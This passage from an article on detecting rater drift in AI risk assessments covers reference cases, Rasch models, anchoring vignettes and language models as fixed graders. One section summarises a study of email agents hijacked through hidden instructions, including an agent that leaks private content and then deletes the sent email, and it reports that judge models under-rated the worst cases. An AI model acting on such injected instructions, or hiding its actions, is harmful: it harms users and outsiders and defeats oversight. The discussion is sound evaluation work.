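|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The averages are the same as before, but a new system with a grade of 2.8 now matches case C, so its grade on the old scale is 3.0, not 3.4. A new system with a grade of 3.1 falls halfway between D and E, so its old-scale grade is 4.5. Adding 0.6 would give only 3.7 and understate the risk of one of the most dangerous systems. At the other end, a system with a grade of 1.5 needs no correction. Organisers can see these differences only if their reference cases cover the whole scale.

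The correction also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. In the MIT rubric, "substantial" physical harm covers a hundredfold range of casualties, and "severe" covers about a ten-thousandfold range. Suppose raters begin to treat every harm as a tenth of its true size. If the cases are spread evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale, half of the "substantial" cases drop a grade, but only a quarter of the "severe" ones do. Organisers whose reference cases were all "substantial" would measure an average fall of 0.5 grades and add 0.5 to the ratings of "severe" systems too, twice the correction those systems need.

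### Choosing the cases to regrade

High grades are usually rare, so organisers may want to regrade equal numbers of cases from each original grade. This can make raters seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems are truly low-risk and 100 are high-risk, and raters get 10% of each kind wrong in both rounds. In round one they grade 180 systems "high", half of them wrongly. The organisers then have 50 "high" systems and 50 "low" ones regraded.

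| Grade in round one | Systems regraded | Graded "high" in round two |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 25 |
| Low | 50 | 5 or 6 |
| Total | 100 | About 30 |

The share of "high" grades falls from 50% to about 30%, even though the raters are as strict as before. Many of the "high" systems got that grade by mistake, and a second look corrects most of those mistakes. If the organisers had drawn 18 "high" and 82 "low" systems, in proportion to the original grades, they would have found 18 "high" grades again.

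*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that the percentage of identical grades can mislead for the same reason. In the example, it is about 70% for the balanced sample and 82% for the proportional one. Reweighting the regraded cases to match the original mix corrects the expected percentage, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

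A better comparison uses second opinions from round one. In the example, a second rater in round one would have agreed with half of the "high" grades. If round-two raters also agree with half, their standard hasn't moved, but if they agree with only 30%, they have probably become more lenient. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, such as the number of cases and the size of the drift. They found that this comparison of cases with the same original grade was effective and that the usual analysis of the whole table was not.

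They also compared tests that use only the order of the grades with tests that treat the grades as equally spaced. The rates at which the best test of each kind correctly detected drift differed by only 1.8 percentage points. But their simulated scales had evenly spaced cut-points, so the difference could be larger for a severity scale with very uneven steps.

Second opinions also show how much agreement to expect when old answers are regraded. In 2020, markers regraded 1,000 answers that nine-year-olds had given in 2012 to each of three reading questions. They gave the same score as in 2012 to 77%, 93% and 83% of the answers, according to *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, from the American government's education statistics office (NCES). Markers working in the same year also disagree, so 77% isn't necessarily poor. For questions with four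 to six possible scores, NCES wants agreement across years to be within 10 percentage points of the earlier agreement between markers.

Markers can drift even when the percentage of unchanged scores is within that tolerance, because the percentage doesn't show whether the other scores rose or fell. If the other 23% of answers all scored lower than before, markers have become stricter, but if half rose and half fell, the average may not have changed. An AI panel should therefore publish the average change in grade across its reference cases as well as the percentage that kept the same grade. It could do this without revealing individual reviewers' grades, which the AI Safety Index keeps confidential.

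### The many-facet Rasch model

When raters grade different cases, a simple average of the reference cases isn't enough, because the lenient raters may have received the most dangerous ones. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the risk of each case and the leniency of each rater together. Its name refers to the several "facets" that influence a grade. In one basic form it is

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = risk − leniency − cut-pointₖ

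Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a case grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade just below. The natural logarithm of their ratio is measured in logits. "Risk" is the case's position on the logit scale, "leniency" is how far the rater's grades tend to fall below the panel's, and "cut-pointₖ" is the risk at which a rater of average leniency is equally likely to choose grade k or the grade just below. Like the ordered probit model, this model lets the analyst estimate unevenly spaced cut-points.

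If the right-hand side is 0, the two probabilities are equal, so a rater who chooses between these two grades picks the higher one 50% of the time. If the rater's leniency rises by 0.5, the logarithm becomes −0.5 and the ratio becomes e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.61. The chance of the higher grade is then 0.61 ÷ 1.61, which is 38%.

The next table shows how the same rise in leniency affects all five grades. The cut-points are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the case has a risk of 1.

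| Grade | Leniency of 0 | Leniency of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Under 1% | 2% |
| Minor | 6% | 13% |
| Substantial | 26% | 36% |
| Severe | 42% | 36% |
| Catastrophic | 26% | 13% |
| Average grade, numbered 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.46 |

The chance of a "catastrophic" rating halves, and the average grade falls by about 0.4. For a case with a risk of 4, the average would fall by only 0.05, from 4.92 to 4.87, because most raters would still choose the top grade. The model therefore avoids one problem with adding a constant, because a rater can shift by the same number of logits on every case without shifting by the same number of grades.

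To measure drift, the analyst estimates each rater's leniency separately for each round while holding the risk of each reference case fixed. The conclusions the analyst can draw from the ratings depend on what the rounds have in common.

| What both rounds share | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Riskier systems and stricter raters look the same |
| Raters | Whether the systems changed, but only if the raters' standards stayed the same |
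| Reference cases | How strict the new panel is compared with the old one |
| Raters and reference cases | How much each returning rater has changed |

The cases that raters grade within a round also have to overlap, though the raters need not all grade the same ones. If Ann and Ben share some cases and Ben and Carla share others, the analyst can compare Ann with Carla through Ben. But if half the panel grades only chatbots and the other half only coding agents, nobody can tell whether the chatbots are safer or their raters are more lenient.

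In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the model to AI safety ratings from five people. Each had judged the same 100 conversations with a chatbot, answering "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about harm, such as whether the chatbot was biased. The raters' leniency differed by up to 2.49 logits. If the rater who reported the most harm had a 78% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers, the rater who reported the least would have had a 22% chance. The paper calls the rater who reported the least harm the most "severe", because the model comes from exams, where a severe marker gives low scores.

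These five raters graded in a single round, so their differences are not drift. The model assumes that all the questions measure the same thing, but Niu and colleagues found from the raters' answers that the six questions measured distinct kinds of harm. Correcting the answers to all six with one leniency figure might overcorrect a rater who is lenient about political bias but strict about misinformation.

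*Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) applies the same type of model to look for drift among the markers of a 2002 American exam in English literature. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly as the marking went on, and others changed how they used particular grades. A single figure for leniency would not have captured either change, so a panel rating AI systems should check for both before it adjusts grades.

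Organisers can also act on drift during a round. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes exam boards that mix answers already scored by experts into each marker's pile. If a marker's scores differ too often from the experts', the board retrains the marker, rescores their work or dismisses them. Organisers of an AI risk rating are unlikely to dismiss an eminent researcher, but they could ask one to reread the rubric and regrade the affected systems. Applying a statistical correction for the original drift to the new grades would correct it twice.

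### Anchoring vignettes

Reference cases work best when the same panel meets repeatedly, but developers who grade their own systems may have no case in common. Surveys have a similar problem, because people in different countries may use the same answers to mean different things. To address this, King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, had respondents rate both themselves and hypothetical people on the same scale. The hypothetical people were presented in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes.

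In this invented example, two AI developers grade three fictional systems and then their own, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional system A: drafts emails | 1 | 2 |
| Fictional system B: sends emails without approval | 2 | 4 |
| Fictional system C: controls a company's bank account | 4 | 5 |
| The developer's own system | 3 | 3 |

Both developers give their own system a 3. But X places its system between B and C, while Y places its system between A and B, so X's system appears to be riskier. This comparison uses only the order of the grades, so the steps between them don't have to be equal.

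The vignette method requires two assumptions, which *Slipping anchor?* defines and proposes ways to test. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same state. If X imagines that system C can make only small payments and Y imagines that it can empty the account, their grades for C mean different things. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way to rate the vignettes and themselves. A developer that grades fictional systems strictly and its own generously breaks this assumption, and the correction then makes its system look even safer. When researchers tested the method on older people in England who reported their own physical and mental abilities, both assumptions failed, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental abilities.

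Developers have a reason to be generous to themselves, so organisers should test response consistency, meaning whether developers grade their own systems by the same standard as the vignettes. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues had people describe and rate their own health, then in a later interview showed them vignettes that were actually descriptions of their own health. An auditor could likewise hide an anonymous description of a developer's own system among the fictional ones. If the developer gives the anonymous version a risk grade of 4 but gives the named system a 3, the self-assessment is too generous. This works only if the staff don't recognise their own system.

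### Changing the rubric without losing the comparison

A panel will sometimes have good reasons to change its rubric, for example to close the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses in the MIT study. The organisers should number and date every version, and state which version each published grade is based on. They should also keep the old versions and a list of all changes, including apparently minor ones such as moving an indicator from one domain to another.

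When a rubric changes, experts' old estimates of a quantity only need to be converted into grades using the new cut-points. If the experts instead graded against a description such as "adequate safeguards", someone has to grade the same systems under both rubrics.

| Round and rubric | Systems graded "moderate" or higher |
|---|---|
| Last year, version 1 | 30 |
| This year, version 1 | 34 |
| This year, version 2 | 46 |

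The published grades alone would show a rise from 30 systems to 46. The double grading shows that the new rubric accounts for 12 of the 16 extra systems. The other four may reflect greater danger, new evidence or drift, and reference cases graded under version 1 can help tell these apart. If raters use both versions, their first grade may influence their second, so it is safer to assign each rater to one version at random or have them wait several weeks between the two.

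Double grading takes time, but a panel can limit it to a sample. The panel shouldn't present grades that mean different things as one continuous series. NCES gives no cross-year agreement figures for its 2008 arts assessment because the scoring procedures had changed.

### Can a language model be a constant rater?

The organisers can store a fixed version of a language model with its instructions, use it to grade this year's systems, and use it again years later. People change their standards, forget the rubric and leave the panel, but the stored model stays the same. Its individual answers may still vary by chance, so the organisers would need to average several runs. A model whose files they can keep is more suitable than a hosted one, which the provider may change or withdraw.

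Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested how well language models apply a seven-level severity scale. The cases were records of AI agents handling email, calendars and files while an attacker tried to take control of them with hidden instructions. On the scale, L0 means no harm, L3 irreversible harm to the user alone, L4 an effect on someone else, L5 giving another person new access, and L6 a chain of increasingly severe harmful actions. A program graded each record with fixed rules, and three language models graded 188 of the records from a plain description.

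| Judge | Same level as the program | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the program, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.88 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 0.97 | +0.01 |

Krippendorff's alpha among the three models was 0.91, far above the agreement of most human panels on AI risk, but the cases were easier to tell apart. The published counts imply that 173 of the 188 records were either L0 or L4, and none were L1 or L2. A judge that could only tell whether an attack had affected an outsider would have scored well.

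The judges did worst at the top of the scale, where a risk panel most needs them. All three judges rated every L6 case as L4. The study had only three L6 cases, so it cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere.

The rubric may be partly to blame, because the judges had to score the "single worst outcome", whereas L6 describes a sequence. The paper's example of L6 is an agent that sends private content to an outsider and then deletes the sent email. Under the study's rules, sending the email is L4 and deleting it is L3, so the severity falls instead of rising. A careful human could also have answered L4.

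A rater who applies the same standard throughout can still produce a misleading trend if the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model always grades L6 cases as L4. With three L6 cases among 94 harmful ones, as in this study, the error lowers the average grade by 0.06 of a level. If attackers improve and 30 of the next 94 cases are L6, it lowers the average by 0.64, and much of the increase in harm would not appear in the published trend.

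The organisers will eventually also want to replace the model, perhaps because it cannot assess newer systems, and this could shift the grades. In Owiredu-Ashley's results, replacing Gemini with Opus would have raised the average grade on the same 188 records by 0.29 of a level, partly because Opus tended to raise harmless records to L2.

*Scalable Delphi* provides similar evidence from a different task, in which simulated panels estimated hidden benchmark scores. With the same procedure, the average error on the Cybench hacking puzzles was 4.0 percentage points when the panel ran on Kimi K2.5 and 10.8 points when it ran on Llama-4 Maverick. Neither study compares successive versions of one model, which may differ less than models from different companies. But a new version may still grade differently from the old one. Donoghue and Sgammato note that exam boards face the same comparability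 problem when they replace an automated scoring engine, even with an improved version of itself.

The old and new models should grade the same reference cases before the old one is withdrawn, ideally alongside some of the human raters. The reference cases should stay unpublished, because a newer model could otherwise be trained on the old grades. Comparing human grades with a language model's can then show that human standards have moved relative to the model's, but people still have to decide which standard is right.

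### When reference cases grow old

Reference cases become less useful as AI changes. How raters grade a chatbot that only answers questions is weak evidence of how they would grade an agent that spends days working on a company's computers. If all the reference cases are old chatbots, raters could keep the same standard for those and become much more lenient about agents without anyone noticing.

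Experts may also change their grade for a reference case because they have learned something. Suppose a panel graded a system "low" three years ago because nobody recognised a weakness described in its file, and the same experts now see the weakness and grade the system "high". Because the evidence is identical, the method counts the change as drift, and correcting for it would discard what the panel has learned. The organisers can ask raters to explain their grades for the reference cases. A rater who cites a recently discovered type of attack has probably learned something, while one who cites the same facts as before has probably moved a cut-point.

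Replacing a few reference cases each round keeps the set relevant and still allows comparison between rounds, provided most cases carry over from one round to the next. But each estimate of the panel's shift between rounds has some error, and these errors accumulate. If each estimate is accurate to within a quarter of a grade, and the errors are independent, the total shift over nine rounds is known only to within about three quarters of a grade.

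For some new systems, no old case will be close enough. The panel should then begin a new series of grades, as NCES did in 2011 when pupils first took its writing test on computers.
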